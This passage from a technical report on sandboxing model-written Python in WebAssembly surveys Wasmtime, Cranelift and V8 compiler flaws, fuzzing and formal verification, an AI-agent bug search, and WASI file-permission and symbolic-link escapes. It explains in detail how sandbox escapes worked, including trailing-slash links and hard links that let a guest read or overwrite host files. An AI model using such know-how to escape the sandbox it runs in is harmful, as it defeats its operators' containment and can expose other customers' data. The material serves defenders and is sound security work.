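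The other, CVE-2026-115889, affected every type of processor. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115889* (2026) classes it as a numeric truncation, in which a number silently overflowed while Cranelift was compiling large input. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) shows that versions 43.0.0 and later were not affected. The only affected release line still supported in October was version 36, a long-term release. The older version 24 line had lost support in August and got no fix for either flaw.

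A third advisory, published on 4 December 2026, covers jump offsets that could overflow at the extreme ends of their ranges. OffSeq's *Cranelift* (2026) lists the releases containing the October fixes among the affected versions, so a server updated in October has to be updated again.

| Flaw | Compiler and processor | What an attack needed | CVSS score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUSTSEC-2023-0090 | Cranelift, x86-64 | a shifted index in a load | 9.9 | 4.0.1, 5.0.1, 6.0.1 |
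| CVE-2026-34971 | Cranelift, aarch64 | 64-bit memory, Spectre mitigations off | 7.8 or 9.0 | 36.0.7, 42.0.2, 43.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-34987 | Winch, aarch64 (x86-64 in theory) | a host that chose Winch | 9.8 or 9.0 | 36.0.7, 42.0.2, 43.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-115889 | Cranelift, all | very large input | 9.9 | 36.0.19; absent from 43.0.0 on |
| CVE-2026-115893 | Cranelift, aarch64 | over about 256,000 branch destinations | 9.9 | 36.0.19, 48.0.7, 49.0.4 |
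| RUSTSEC-2026-0637 | Cranelift | jumps at the ends of their range | 9.8 | 36.0.24, 48.0.11, 50.0.4, 51.0.1 |

These scores are for attacks in which the attacker chooses the module. The Hacker News therefore sees the greatest risk for services that compile other people's modules, and gives the example of Fastly, a cloud company that runs customers' code in Wasmtime.

A Python sandbox is less exposed to these errors because the attacker supplies only a script. CPython may well contain loads of the kind that were miscompiled in 2023, since C programs often read from tables of 8-byte entries. But a script would have to make one of those loads use an index of more than half a billion, which would probably require a separate bug in the interpreter.

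This advantage disappears if the agent writes Rust or C and the host compiles the result to Wasm. It shrinks if the sandbox accepts outside Python packages that contain compiled code. It is also lost in Pyodide if a script can reach the JavaScript engine, because the script can then compile a new module with instructions the attacker chose.

### Errors that stay inside the guest

Some serious-sounding miscompilations give the guest no new access. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package* includes one from 2022 in which Cranelift mishandled constant divisors on aarch64. Cranelift should have preserved the value of the 32-bit divisor 0xFFFFFFFE, about 4.3 billion, when placing it in a 64-bit register. Instead, it treated the number as negative and filled the upper half of the register with ones, so the program divided by about 18 quintillion.

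Other compiler errors affected vector instructions on x86-64, which work on several numbers at once. In one from 2023, shifting a pair of 64-bit numbers by a constant greater than 32 gave a wrong second number. In another, an off-by-one error made an instruction pick the wrong bytes. RustSec's *Advisories for package 'wasmtime'* rates both errors "low" and the 35-bit flaw of the same year "critical".

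The large gap in severity makes sense for a hostile guest, which can already compute any number and so gains nothing new from a wrong quotient. If the guest uses the quotient as an index, the compiled code still treats it as a 32-bit index and confines the access as usual. In the escapes, the error came later, when the compiler turned a number into a machine address or a jump.

For a non-malicious script, the ranking may be reversed. The company that wanted its sales summarised would get a false total without any warning. A wrong result may also break a safety check in CPython's C code and let a script corrupt the interpreter, though that damage stays inside linear memory.

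The distinction has exceptions. In 2026, Wasmtime's developers fixed an error in how Winch handled the instruction that returns the size of a function table. With 64-bit tables, the error only produced a wrong number, but that number could contain data from the host's stack, which the guest could not have calculated. The Bytecode Alliance rates the flaw's severity as low, at 2.3. In a Cranelift flaw from 2022, the machine code itself may have been correct. According to GitLab, the compiler left out some of the records the runtime uses to track which objects a function is still using. The runtime could then free an object too early, and the guest would go on using memory that might by then hold something else.

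Two flaws fixed in 2026 caused reads outside the guest's memory but did not reveal any data. Both affected instructions on 64-bit floating-point numbers on x86-64 and made the processor load 16 bytes instead of the 8 it needed. NixOS's *Wasmtime segfault or unused out-of-sandbox load with f64.copysign operator on x86-64* describes the first, which affects an instruction that copies a number's sign. The second, described in JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1357*, occurs on processors that lack the SSE3 instructions and affects `f64x2.splat`, which makes two copies of a number.

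Take a linear memory of 262,144 bytes. Loading the last 8 bytes, from 262,136 to 262,143, is valid. The miscompiled load continued to byte 262,151, so what happened depended on the host's settings:

- With guard pages and page-fault traps both on, the load ran into the guard region, and the runtime could stop the guest with a trap. A valid program might fail, but the host kept running.
- With guard pages on but page-fault traps off, nothing caught the fault, and the host process could crash.
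- With guard pages off, the processor did load the extra bytes. They ended up in the upper half of a register, which the guest has no way to read unless Cranelift has another bug. JuliaLang reports that nobody knew of one.

The guard region was designed to catch addresses that are too large, but here it also caught a load that read too many bytes. NixOS therefore advises against disabling guard pages as a workaround, even though doing so avoids the crash.

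### V8, the engine under Node.js and Deno

Pyodide's interpreter goes through a different set of compilers, those in V8. One, called Liftoff, compiles Wasm quickly and plays a similar role to Winch, while slower ones optimize the code. V8 also keeps JavaScript and Wasm objects in the same heap, the area of memory where a program stores its objects. Newer Wasm features let modules create structured objects, and V8 must track each object's type. If it treats an object of one type as another, an error called type confusion, it may read a number as an address.

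*CVE-2025-5959* (Linz, 2025) explains a flaw of this kind using V8's patch. Wasm has separate types for references that may be null (empty) and references that always point to an object. Compiled code can use the second kind without checking for null. When V8 compared two such types, it looked only at the object type they referred to and ignored whether null was allowed. It could therefore treat two different types as equal, and a null could reach code that didn't check for it. The patch makes V8 compare the types' other properties too.

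GitHub Security Lab reported another type confusion the same year. A JavaScript object can inherit properties from another object, called its prototype. V8 caches the location of an inherited property and discards the cached location if the prototype changes. An experimental feature allowed Wasm objects in the prototype chain, but V8 did not track changes to prototypes further up the chain from them. It could therefore keep using a cached location after an object's layout had changed.

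According to the report, this flaw might let an attacker run code in Chrome's page-rendering process if they also had a way out of V8's heap sandbox, a second boundary inside that process. V8 reserves a large range of addresses for its heap and tries to ensure that a corrupted reference in the heap can only point within that range. An attacker who has made V8 confuse two types then needs a second flaw to reach the rest of the process. The sandbox is a build option, so an operator should check whether their version of Node.js or Deno includes it.

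Even where it is present, it protects a server less than it protects a browser. It does not separate objects within the heap from one another. If Pyodide runs in the application's own Node.js process, access keys and customer records stored in JavaScript variables may be in the same range. A server also lacks the outer sandbox that surrounds a browser tab, unless someone sets up a substitute.

### Use in real attacks

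Attackers have exploited V8's compiler errors. S2W's *Quick Overview of Google Chrome Type Confusion Vulnerability* (2024) describes CVE-2024-7971, a flaw in how Liftoff handled loops. When preparing registers for a loop, the compiler did not strictly check the types of the values they would hold. On 13 August 2024, eight days before the patch, a North Korean group known as Citrine Sleet used the flaw to run code in Chrome's rendering process. The group needed a second flaw, in the Windows kernel, to escape the browser's sandbox and install a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence. The CVE Program's *CVE-2024-7971* records that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 August.

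Google patched another V8 flaw, CVE-2026-85046, on 3 September 2026, and WA SOC's *Chromium V8 Type Confusion* (2026), a notice from the government of Western Australia, confirms that an exploit was already in use. Hive Pro's *CVE-2026-85046* attributes the flaw to an error in two of V8's optimizing compilers, Maglev and TurboFan, that let attackers read and write the JavaScript heap. Wasm does not seem to have been involved. Node.js users may wait longer than Chrome users for V8 fixes. Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-85046* (2026) lists Node.js 22 and 24 as unaffected but says that no fix is planned for two older Node.js packages.

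Wasmtime has no comparable public history. According to The Hacker News, its maintainers had reported no attacks using the October 2026 flaws, and neither flaw was in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October. This is only mildly reassuring, because browsers have far more users, which has given attackers more reason to study V8, and the catalogue can include only attacks that someone noticed. On a server that runs model-written code, a few traps from failed attempts would be hard to notice.

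## How compiler errors are found and prevented

The rule behind the 2023 escape gave the right address for every index below about half a billion, so a handwritten test would probably have passed. Wasmtime's developers look for such errors with fuzzing, formal verification and, since the spring of 2026, language models. Researchers have also built tools that check a compiler's output, and compilers whose output is guaranteed to stay in the sandbox.

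### Fuzzing and what it misses

A fuzzer runs a program on randomly generated inputs and looks for failures. Random bytes are of little use for testing a Wasm compiler, because the validator rejects them before they reach the compiler. The fuzzer instead builds random modules that follow Wasm's typing rules, runs each one in Wasmtime and in another engine, and compares the results. If the engines return different numbers, at least one has a bug, so nobody has to work out the right answer in advance. The comparison works because Wasm's results are almost always predictable. Bosamiya, Lim and Parno point out in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (2022) that the only exceptions are the floating-point values that mean "not a number".

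This method is better at catching wrong numbers than sandbox escapes. With the 2023 flaw, for example, a test module with a small memory should have trapped when it used the index 0x38000000, but the compiled code would have accessed an address beyond the protected range. If the process had no memory there, the processor would have raised a fault, which the runtime would have reported as a trap. Both engines would have trapped, so comparing them would have shown no difference.

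Programs that should trap are also hard to test because fuzzers often avoid generating traps. A random program tends to trap early, which leaves the rest of it untested. According to the Bytecode Alliance, Wasmtime's developers have found it much harder to check that invalid programs trap than that valid ones behave correctly. Code that passes text between modules had the same gap in its testing. A fuzzer checked that valid strings arrived intact, but none sent malformed strings, and in April 2026 that code turned out to have three vulnerabilities.

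The errors that fuzzing can find also depend on the processor it runs on. *CLIR* (2026), which presents a new fuzzer for Cranelift, lists four processor families that the compiler supports. Each has its own files of lowering rules, so running compiled programs on x86-64 machines does not test the aarch64 rules. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service for open-source projects, runs Wasmtime's continuous fuzzing but has no aarch64 machines. Wasmtime's policy requires continuous fuzzing for its best-supported features where applicable, yet neither Cranelift nor Winch had it on aarch64. Developers ran the fuzzers there by hand, and only when they were working on related code.

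Both critical flaws of April 2026 could be exploited on aarch64. The Bytecode Alliance calls the missing fuzzing a significant shortcoming but does not know whether fuzzing would have found the flaws. A fuzzer would have had to vary the host's settings as well as the program to trigger CVE-2026-34971.

### Proving a lowering rule correct

Formal verification covers all inputs at once. *Lightweight, Modular Verification for WebAssembly-to-Native Instruction Selection* (VanHattum, Pardeshi and colleagues, 2024) describes Crocus, a tool that checks Cranelift's lowering rules one at a time. Developers annotate each term in a rule with a description of what it computes. Crocus turns the rule into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy the formula or shows that none exist.

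Their example is a rule for rotating a number to the right, which moves every bit one or more places and puts the bits that fall off the end back at the top. The processor has an instruction that does this for a 64-bit register, and a simple rule would use it for every rotation.

Suppose the number has only 8 bits. Cranelift keeps it in the lowest 8 bits of a 64-bit register, and the other 56 can contain anything. The rule is correct for 8-bit numbers if the following equation holds for every number x, every rotation amount y, and every register value r whose lowest 8 bits are x:

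`lowest8(rotate64(r, y)) = rotate8(x, y)`

Crocus uses the solver to search for values that make the equation false, such as x = 00000001 and y = 1, with zeros in the rest of the register. An 8-bit rotation should give 10000000. The 64-bit instruction instead moves the 1 to the top bit of the register, 56 places too high, leaving the lowest 8 bits all zero. The rule is therefore wrong for 8-bit numbers, and Cranelift's real rules build narrow rotations out of shifts.

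For 64-bit numbers, the solver finds no counterexample, which proves the rule for all 2^128 combinations of x and y. A rule that can never apply would also pass this test, so Crocus first checks that at least one input satisfies the rule's conditions. An optional check looks for a second, different set of inputs that satisfies them, and it exposed a rule in Cranelift that never fired in practice.

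VanHattum and colleagues applied Crocus to 98 rules covering the integer operations of Wasm 1.0 on aarch64. It verified 86 rules for every integer width, and the solver timed out on at least one width for 10 others. Crocus also reproduced three known bugs, including the 35-bit address flaw on x86-64, and found two new ones.

The proof does not cover the step that inserts Wasm's safety checks or the later step that assigns values to registers, although Cranelift has a separate checker for register assignment. Crocus could not represent traps or changes to memory, and its results depended on the developers' annotations being correct.

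*Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics* (McLoughlin, Sheng et al., 2025) addresses several of these limits with Arrival, a successor to Crocus. Cranelift often applies ten or more rules in a row to produce a few machine instructions. Crocus needed a description of every intermediate step, but Arrival can combine the rules and check the whole chain. Combining them without restriction would give more than 487 million possibilities for aarch64, so developers choose where to split the chains. Arrival takes 93% of its machine-instruction descriptions from Arm's official specification.

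Arrival also covers loads. It models only the address and size of each memory access, not the whole memory, and checks that both stay the same after lowering. A load from the wrong address, as in the 2023 and 2026 escapes, would fail this check. McLoughlin and colleagues verified 10,807 paths through the rules. Arrival could check 97.8% of the paths it covers within 11 minutes on ordinary hardware, fast enough to run whenever someone changes the compiler.

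They also found a bug in a division rule that Crocus had passed. Dividing the 8-bit number −128 by −1 gives 128, which does not fit in 8 signed bits, so the program should trap. To detect this case, the compiled code subtracted 1 from −128 and looked for an overflow, but it did so in 32 bits, where −129 fits. Crocus had relied on a handwritten description of what the overflow check was supposed to do, and nobody had verified the check itself. The bug did not affect Wasm guests because Wasm has no integer type narrower than 32 bits.

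### Why a verified compiler had a critical bug

The faulty rule behind CVE-2026-34971 was newer than the formal model, so nobody had verified it. Once the developers updated the formal model, the verifier detected the same bug that they had found by searching with a language model. Verification could have caught the error before release if someone had run it on the new code.

The verification research and Wasmtime were still separate projects. VanHattum proposed adding Crocus to Wasmtime's repository in 2024, according to a discussion archived by the Bytecode Alliance. The tool is described as a prototype in Wasmtime's documentation. In January 2026, three months before the advisory, Jang asked in *The new rule verifier* whether there was a plan to integrate Arrival.

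Even an up-to-date model would have left large gaps. The systematic verification covers aarch64, partly because Arm publishes a machine-readable specification. It does not cover the full set of x86-64 rules, although most production systems have historically run on x86-64. Winch does not use lowering rules, so neither tool could have found CVE-2026-34987.

### Checking the output, or generating safe code

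Another approach is to verify the machine code instead of the compiler. Johnson, Thien and colleagues (2021) built VeriWasm, described in *Доверяй, но проверяй* ("Trust, but verify"), to check x86-64 code from Lucet. Lucet reserved 8 GiB for each memory, with 4 GiB for use and 4 GiB as a guard region.

VeriWasm goes through each function and tracks whether each register holds the start address of linear memory, a number below 2^32, or an unknown value. It accepts a load only if the address is the start of linear memory plus two numbers below 2^32, which always add up to less than 8 GiB. A register that the code has just truncated to 32 bits counts as a number below 2^32, but after a call to another function, VeriWasm treats the register as unknown again. Similar checks confine the program's stack accesses, global variable accesses and jumps.

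Bosamiya and colleagues built two compilers that guarantee sandboxing in different ways. The first, vWasm, comes with a machine-checked proof that its output stays in the sandbox for every input, including malicious modules. The second, rWasm, translates the module into safe Rust, the part of the language in which the Rust compiler enforces memory safety, and the Rust compiler then produces the machine code.

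All three tools confine the guest but do not cover the host functions. In *WaVe* (2023), Johnson, Laufer and colleagues built a runtime for those functions and used automated verification to show that its code keeps the guest's memory isolated when handling requests for files or network connections.

| Tool | Guarantee | What it still trusts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriWasm | a compiled module stays within its own memory and code | its disassembler and its model of x86-64 | about 10 functions checked per second, nothing at run time |
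| vWasm | every module it compiles stays in the sandbox | its model of x86-64 | slower programs than with unverified compilers |
| rWasm | every module it compiles stays in the sandbox | the Rust compiler | little or no loss of speed |
| WaVe | the runtime's host functions preserve isolation | its model of the operating system | speed competitive with unverified runtimes |

*Building a Safety Verifier for WASM* (UCSD CNS, 2020) reports that VeriWasm took a median of six and a half minutes to verify each program that companies ran on Fastly's service. At ten functions per second, a module with 10,000 functions would take about 17 minutes. That is a long wait for a service that accepts new modules all day, but it would be acceptable for a server that compiles one Python interpreter and reuses it for every script.

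These guarantees cover only confinement and depend on the trusted parts in the table. VeriWasm has a machine-checked proof that it accepts only safe programs, yet it missed CVE-2021-32629, a sandbox escape in Lucet and Wasmtime. Bosamiya and colleagues attribute the miss to a specification that handled signed numbers incorrectly.

The Rust compiler has errors too. It normally generates machine code with LLVM, a widely used compiler backend. A conference abstract from SPLASH (2025) describes arm-tv, a tool that checks LLVM's aarch64 output against the code it came from. Its developers found 40 previously unknown miscompilations, most of which have since been fixed. It is unclear from the abstract whether any of them could break a sandbox, but rWasm relies on this backend on aarch64.

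A host cannot simply add these tools to Wasmtime, because VeriWasm expects code from Lucet and the others are separate compilers or runtimes. Pyodide users benefit even less, because none of the tools works on V8. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents an engine that compiles speculatively while a program runs, as V8 does, and whose machine code is verified. Switching V8 to such a design would be a far larger project than adding a checker.

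### The search with language models

In spring 2026, Wasmtime developers from Mozilla, UC San Diego, Akamai and F5 spent three weeks searching for vulnerabilities with language models. Shun Kashiwa of UC San Diego built the harness, a program that directs several AI agents. The agents analysed Wasmtime's code for different processors and compilers, then tried to confirm each suspected bug with a working demonstration, because a model can describe a convincing bug that does not exist.

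The developers concentrated on code generation in Cranelift and Winch. They also searched the parts of the runtime written in unsafe Rust, where the programmer has to ensure memory safety. Chris Fallin of F5 wrote prompts for the two compilers, Bobby Holley of Mozilla contributed techniques from a similar search of Firefox, and Alex Crichton of Akamai led the repairs. On 9 April the project published 11 advisories from the search:

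| Part of Wasmtime | Advisories | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Winch | 4 | 1 critical, 2 moderate, 1 low |
| Cranelift | 2 | 1 critical, 1 moderate |
| Strings passed between components | 3 | 3 moderate |
| Other runtime code | 2 | 1 moderate, 1 low |

Components are modules packaged with a description of the richer data types they exchange, such as strings and lists. A twelfth advisory that day covered a low-severity bug that a user had found in ordinary use.

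According to the Bytecode Alliance, the 12 advisories were three times as many as Wasmtime published in all of 2025. Two were critical, which doubled the number of critical advisories in the project's history. The search became less productive after the first week, and nobody found another distinct vulnerability after the second week.

It also found many minor bugs with no security impact. The developers fixed these in the main version, but the project's policy is not to copy such fixes to older release lines. Companies that stay on a long-term release for stability therefore get security patches but not fixes for these minor bugs.

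Nine of the 11 listed flaws don't affect a Python sandbox that runs CPython as an ordinary module compiled with Cranelift on x86-64, because they involve Winch, aarch64 or components. Of the other two, the `f64x2.splat` error occurs only on processors without SSE3 instructions. The second could leak data between guests if the host uses Wasmtime's pooling allocator, which reuses memory from finished guests. Its severity score is low, but it matters for a server with many customers.

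### A weak boundary, or one being cleaned?

Wasmtime's advisories jumped from four to 12 just after its developers started searching for bugs with a much better tool. Many of the flaws were old, so the jump does not show that Wasmtime had become less safe. The low count in 2025 now looks like a result of weaker searching, as does the mild severity of that autumn's releases. Crichton (2025), in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2025-10-24*, gave "low" as the highest severity rating, and Crichton's notice for 11 November did the same.

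The argument that the sandbox boundary is being cleared of flaws depends on who found them and how quickly new discoveries stopped. Wasmtime's own developers found 11 of the 12 flaws and released fixes along with the advisories. The search also found that `f64x2.splat` still had a fault that the project had fixed in January in the sign-copying instruction described by NixOS.

If two weeks had been enough to clean the compilers, serious compiler flaws should have become rare afterwards. For a while the record was fairly encouraging:

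- Crichton's notice for 30 April rated nothing above moderate.
- On 21 May the project fixed a high-severity flaw, but it was in WASI's file permissions, as Crichton's notice for that release records.
- A medium-severity advisory in June, listed by Positive Technologies in *PT-2026-53648 · Crates.Io · Wasmtime-Wasi* (2026), also concerned the WASI code.
- Two advisories on 31 July were rated low. One, RustSec's *Stores can mix up type indices between engines* (2026), involved confusion between separate Wasmtime engines, and the other, *Preemption and traps during bulk operations enable breaking internal VM state* (2026), involved interrupted operations.

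That summer RustSec also listed a more serious flaw, with a high impact on confidentiality and integrity both in Wasmtime and beyond it. The two Cranelift flaws rated 9.9 followed in October, and the one rated 9.8 in December.

The October flaw in long branch lists on aarch64 is the best test of the April search. The developers had to fix it in version 36, which predates the search, and in version 49, which came after, so it was almost certainly in the code that the agents examined. The third week without a discovery showed only that those models and prompts had stopped finding bugs, since at least one critical bug remained.

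The boundary was weaker than its record before 2026 suggested, but it is getting stronger as developers remove old flaws. It is hard to estimate how many are left, and new features will add others. For example, RustSec's *Guest controlled-size host heap allocation through WASIp3 streams* describes a flaw that let a guest make the host allocate too much memory. The flaw affected only versions from 46.0.0 onwards, which suggests that it arrived with new code. A cautious operator can leave out features that the Python interpreter does not need.

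### What the project changed

After the April search, the Bytecode Alliance said it would require language models to be used to search for vulnerabilities in every future feature proposed for tier 1, its highest level of support. It also planned to keep the Wasmtime-specific parts of the harness in the project's repository and to look for a provider that could run such searches continuously.

Wasmtime's developers promised to speed up work on adding formal verification to the runtime's automatic tests, so that every change to a lowering rule would have to pass verification. That would directly address the failure behind CVE-2026-34971, and Arrival's 11-minute run suggests that it is practical. The developers were more tentative about fuzzing. They said they would explore tests for programs that should trap and look for a way to fuzz continuously on aarch64, and they asked companies with suitable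 machines to help. It is unclear whether the verification or the aarch64 fuzzing was running by December 2026.

Operators get some warning of security releases. Crichton announced the April release three days ahead in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* (2026). The February release had six days' notice and the May release had one. A company that runs untrusted code in Wasmtime should therefore be able to update within a day. Attackers can use language models too, and they can use a published fix to locate the flaw in servers that have not installed it.

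## Files, network and clocks through WASI

A Python script can easily reach host functions, though it can rarely trigger a compiler flaw. In a WASI build of CPython, everyday functions such as `open`, `os.rename` and `os.symlink` call the host. A mistake in that host code can let the script access a file it should not, even if every bounds check works correctly.

WASI's functions are ordinary code. Wasmtime's developers write them in Rust, and the functions run with all the permissions of the host process.

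### One file read, step by step

Suppose the sales table is at `/srv/runs/41/in/sales.csv` on the server, and the model's script opens `/data/sales.csv`.

1. Before the guest starts, the host opens the directory `/srv/runs/41/in` and registers it as read-only under the name `/data`. A directory that the host hands over in this way is called a preopen. Wasmtime's source code starts with an empty list of preopens, so a host that skips this step gives the guest no files at all.
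2. CPython calls `open` in the C library, which is also part of the guest. The library has already fetched the list of preopens, each with a name and a descriptor (a number that stands for an open file or directory). It finds that `/data` matches and calls the host function with that descriptor and the relative path `sales.csv`.
3. Wasmtime looks up the descriptor in a table that it keeps for this guest. It then works out from the request's options whether the call would change anything. If it would, and the preopen is read-only, the call fails before the operating system is involved.
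4. Wasmtime resolves the path and makes sure that it stays inside the directory.
5. The operating system opens the file. Wasmtime stores the handle together with the preopen's permissions and returns a new descriptor to the guest.
6. When the script reads from that descriptor, the host copies the bytes into the guest's linear memory.

The guest never receives the path `/srv/runs/41/in` and could not use it anyway, because every request starts from a descriptor the guest already holds.

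Most of the difficulty is in step 4. A request for `../../40/in/sales.csv` would leave the directory and reach another customer's run. A check of the path's text could reject that request, but it would miss symbolic links. A symbolic link is a small file containing a path, which the operating system normally follows. If the input directory has a link called `archive` that points to `/srv/backups`, the path `archive/2025.csv` looks harmless but leads outside the directory. After a link is followed, `..` also refers to the parent of the link's target instead of the directory that contains the link.

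Since version 5.6, Linux has had a system call, `openat2`, that lets a program have the kernel resolve a whole path and refuse if it leaves a given directory. On systems without this call, the runtime has to walk the path itself, one name at a time, and check every link on the way. Two of the most serious file flaws of 2026 affected only systems where the runtime could not leave all path resolution to the kernel.

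Preopens can also mislead the person who configures them. A Wasmtime project issue from June 2026, *WASI preopen ambiguity in POSIX-like runtimes can break path equivalence*, describes a host that maps one directory to `/` and another to `/lib`. The second mapping does not fully hide a `lib` folder inside the first directory, as a Linux mount would. In tests with C++ and Rust programs, opening `/lib/marker.txt` reached the second directory, but opening `/` and then looking up `lib/marker.txt` from there reached the file in the first. This is not a sandbox escape, because the host had granted access to the whole first directory, but a developer who maps a cleaned `config` folder over a real one leaves the real one reachable.

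Wasmtime gives the guest the real clock unless the host substitutes another. A coarser clock makes timing attacks on speculative execution harder, and a fixed clock with a fixed source of random numbers makes a failed run easier to repeat. The guest receives only the environment variables that the host lists, unless the host uses Wasmtime's option to copy all of its own variables, including any passwords.

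### Three versions and the Component Model

Developers often call WASI 0.2 "preview 2" and WASI 0.3 "preview 3". Preview 1 is the original interface.

| | Preview 1 | Preview 2 (WASI 0.2) | Preview 3 (WASI 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the guest passes | numbers, and addresses in its linear memory | typed values | typed values, with asynchronous calls and streams |
| Network | only sockets that the host has already opened | new connections, if the host permits them | new connections, if the host permits them |
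| CPython | current WASI builds | skipped | next target |

In preview 1, a program passes a path to the host as two numbers, the address where the text starts and its length. The host must check that this range lies inside linear memory before reading the text. Every language needs its own code to convert its strings into this form.

Preview 2 moved WASI onto the Component Model, the standard for packaging modules as components that exchange typed values such as strings, records and handles. For example, Preview 2 provides the list of preopens as pairs of a directory handle and a string. Two components can call each other even if one is written in Rust and the other in Python. Because each component has its own linear memory, they can't pass data by address, so the runtime copies every value between them.

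The choice of WASI version has a limited effect on security. In Wasmtime, the versions share their underlying file code, as Wasmtime's preview 3 source shows, so a mistake in a permission check usually affects all of them. Each version also has its own outer layer, and a few bugs are in only one of these layers. For example, Docker's *CVE-2026-54786* describes a leak of file descriptors that affects only the preview 1 code.

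### Permission checks that missed a case

Until the summer of 2026, a Wasmtime host set separate permissions for each preopen's directory and the files in it. Directory permissions covered listing the directory or changing what it contains, and file permissions covered reading or writing the files. Docs.rs' *wasmtime-wasi 45.0.2* still shows both. A host could allow changes to a directory while making its files read-only, and two flaws depended on such settings.

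The first is CVE-2026-47261, the file-permission flaw that Wasmtime's developers fixed on 21 May. A program can ask for a file to be truncated, or cut to zero length, as it opens it. In Wasmtime's code, each option for opening a file has two effects: it sets a flag for the operating system, and it records whether the request counts as reading or writing. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026) explains that the branch for truncation set the flag but recorded nothing. The permission check then treated the request as a plain read and let it through. The repair is a single line that records a write:

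`open_mode |= OpenMode::WRITE;`

The guest could empty a file that it was only supposed to read, but it could not read anything new or write content of its own choice. GitLab scores the flaw at 7.5, which seems high because the flaw requires permission to change the directory, and that usually includes permission to delete the files in it. The `wasmtime` command-line tool was not affected because it always gave the guest full write access to files, so there was no restriction to bypass.

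CVE-2026-58494, disclosed a month later, gave the guest more access by letting it overwrite read-only files. A hard link is a second name for an existing file, so a change made under either name changes the same data. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime-Wasi package* describes a host with two preopens, one with read-only files and one with writable files. The guest could create a hard link in the writable preopen to a file in the read-only one, then overwrite the file under its new name. Moving the file had the same effect. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-58494* (2026), Wasmtime checked the permissions of the two directories but did not compare the permissions of the files, and the flaw affected all three versions of WASI.

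A Python sandbox could plausibly have had this configuration. CPython normally loads its standard library from files, so the host often has one preopen for the library and another for the script's output. If all customers share the library directory, a script that can overwrite a file in it can change the code that runs for everyone else. A host that denied changes to both the library directory and its files was probably safe, because the directory check would have blocked the link.

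Wasmtime now blocks links and moves between preopens with different permissions. Its developers have also replaced the two kinds of permission with one. According to Wasmtime's *Enum FsPerms*, a preopen is either read-only or read-write, and read-only prevents creating, changing or deleting files. This is a better repair than either patch because nobody can now configure the mix of permissions that caused these two flaws.

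### Links that led outside

The next two flaws were worse because the guest could leave its directories. *UNIX Symbolic Link (Symlink) Following*, a list kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes both. They involve a slash at the end of a path, which means that the name should be a directory. If the name is a symbolic link, some operating systems follow it to check whether it leads to a directory, even when the program has set an option not to.

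CVE-2026-115392 became public on 20 August 2026. Wasmtime relied on the Rust library cap-std to keep paths inside a directory, and cap-std mishandled links with trailing slashes on macOS and on Linux kernels without `openat2`. A guest with write access to at least one of its directories could read and write every file the host process could. A guest with only read access could reach host files if a suitable link already existed in its directory.

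In October, the Wasmtime project disclosed CVE-2026-118688, which affected macOS and FreeBSD. When a guest renamed a symbolic link using a path with a trailing slash, Wasmtime put the slash back before passing the path to the operating system, which then followed the link. A guest with write access could move host directories into its own and then read or change their contents.

Go's standard library had the same flaw. Its `os.Root` feature is meant to confine file access to one directory, but according to Chainguard's *CVE-2026-39822*, on Unix systems it followed a link out of the directory if the path ended in a slash. Wasmer, another server runtime for Wasm, had a different link problem in 2024. According to GitLab, a program could crash Wasmer by creating a link that pointed outside the allowed directory and then opening it.

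An attacker who influenced a model-written Python script could have exploited either Wasmtime flaw through the link and rename functions in the standard `os` module, without memory corruption or a specially built module. For a Python sandbox on an affected system, these flaws were more dangerous than the compiler flaws with higher scores. Neither affected an up-to-date Linux server, but developers' Macs were vulnerable, and many people try out agents on those machines with their own documents and keys on the disk.

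### Device names on Windows

Windows reserves certain file names for devices. `COM1` refers to a serial port and `LPT1` to a printer port in any directory. A sandbox on Windows therefore has to refuse these names, even though they look like the names of ordinary files inside the preopen.

Wasmtime blocked a list of Windows device names, but the list omitted versions with superscript digits, such as `COM¹`, which Windows also accepts. GitLab's *CVE-2024-51745* (2024) reports that a guest with access to any directory could reach devices attached to those ports, such as modems and printers, or network resources mapped to them. Only Windows hosts were affected. The omission came from cap-std, which had its own advisory and fix.

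GitLab scores this flaw at 10.0, the maximum, while OSV's *CVE-2024-51745* (2024) gives 2.3. The scores use different versions of CVSS, but they also differ because GitLab's assumes complete loss of confidentiality and control, while OSV's assumes a small effect on each. The lower score fits most servers better, since few have anything sensitive on a serial port, but it would understate the risk to a factory computer that controls machinery through one.

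| Flaw | Hosts affected | CVSS score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-51745, device names | Windows | 10.0 or 2.3 | 24.0.2, 25.0.3, 26.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-47261, truncation | changeable directory with read-only files | 7.5 | 24.0.9, 36.0.10, 44.0.2 |
| CVE-2026-58494, hard links and renames | preopens with different file permissions | 6.5 | 24.0.11, 36.0.12, 45.0.3, 46.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-115392, trailing slashes | macOS, Linux without `openat2` | 8.8 | 24.0.13, 36.0.14, 46.0.3, 47.0.4 |
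| CVE-2026-118688, renamed links | macOS, FreeBSD | 8.8 | 36.0.18, 48.0.6, 49.0.3 |

### Strings between components

The three string flaws that Wasmtime's developers found in April 2026 were memory errors in the code that copies strings between components, not in the compiler.

To pass a string, the runtime calls an allocation function in the receiving component, which returns the address where the text should go. The runtime then copies the text there, converting it if the two components use different encodings. The receiving component may also be hostile, so the runtime has to check that address as carefully as any other guest input.

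Docker's *CVE-2026-35195* describes how a guest could make the host write a string anywhere up to 4 GiB from the start of the guest's memory. With default settings, Wasmtime reserves exactly that much address space for each memory, so a write outside the guest's memory hit an inaccessible page. Wasmtime can turn a page fault into a trap when the guest's own code causes it, but here the host's code caused it, so the whole process stopped, along with every other guest in it. On a host that reserved less address space and had removed the guard pages, the write could corrupt the host's data or another guest's memory.

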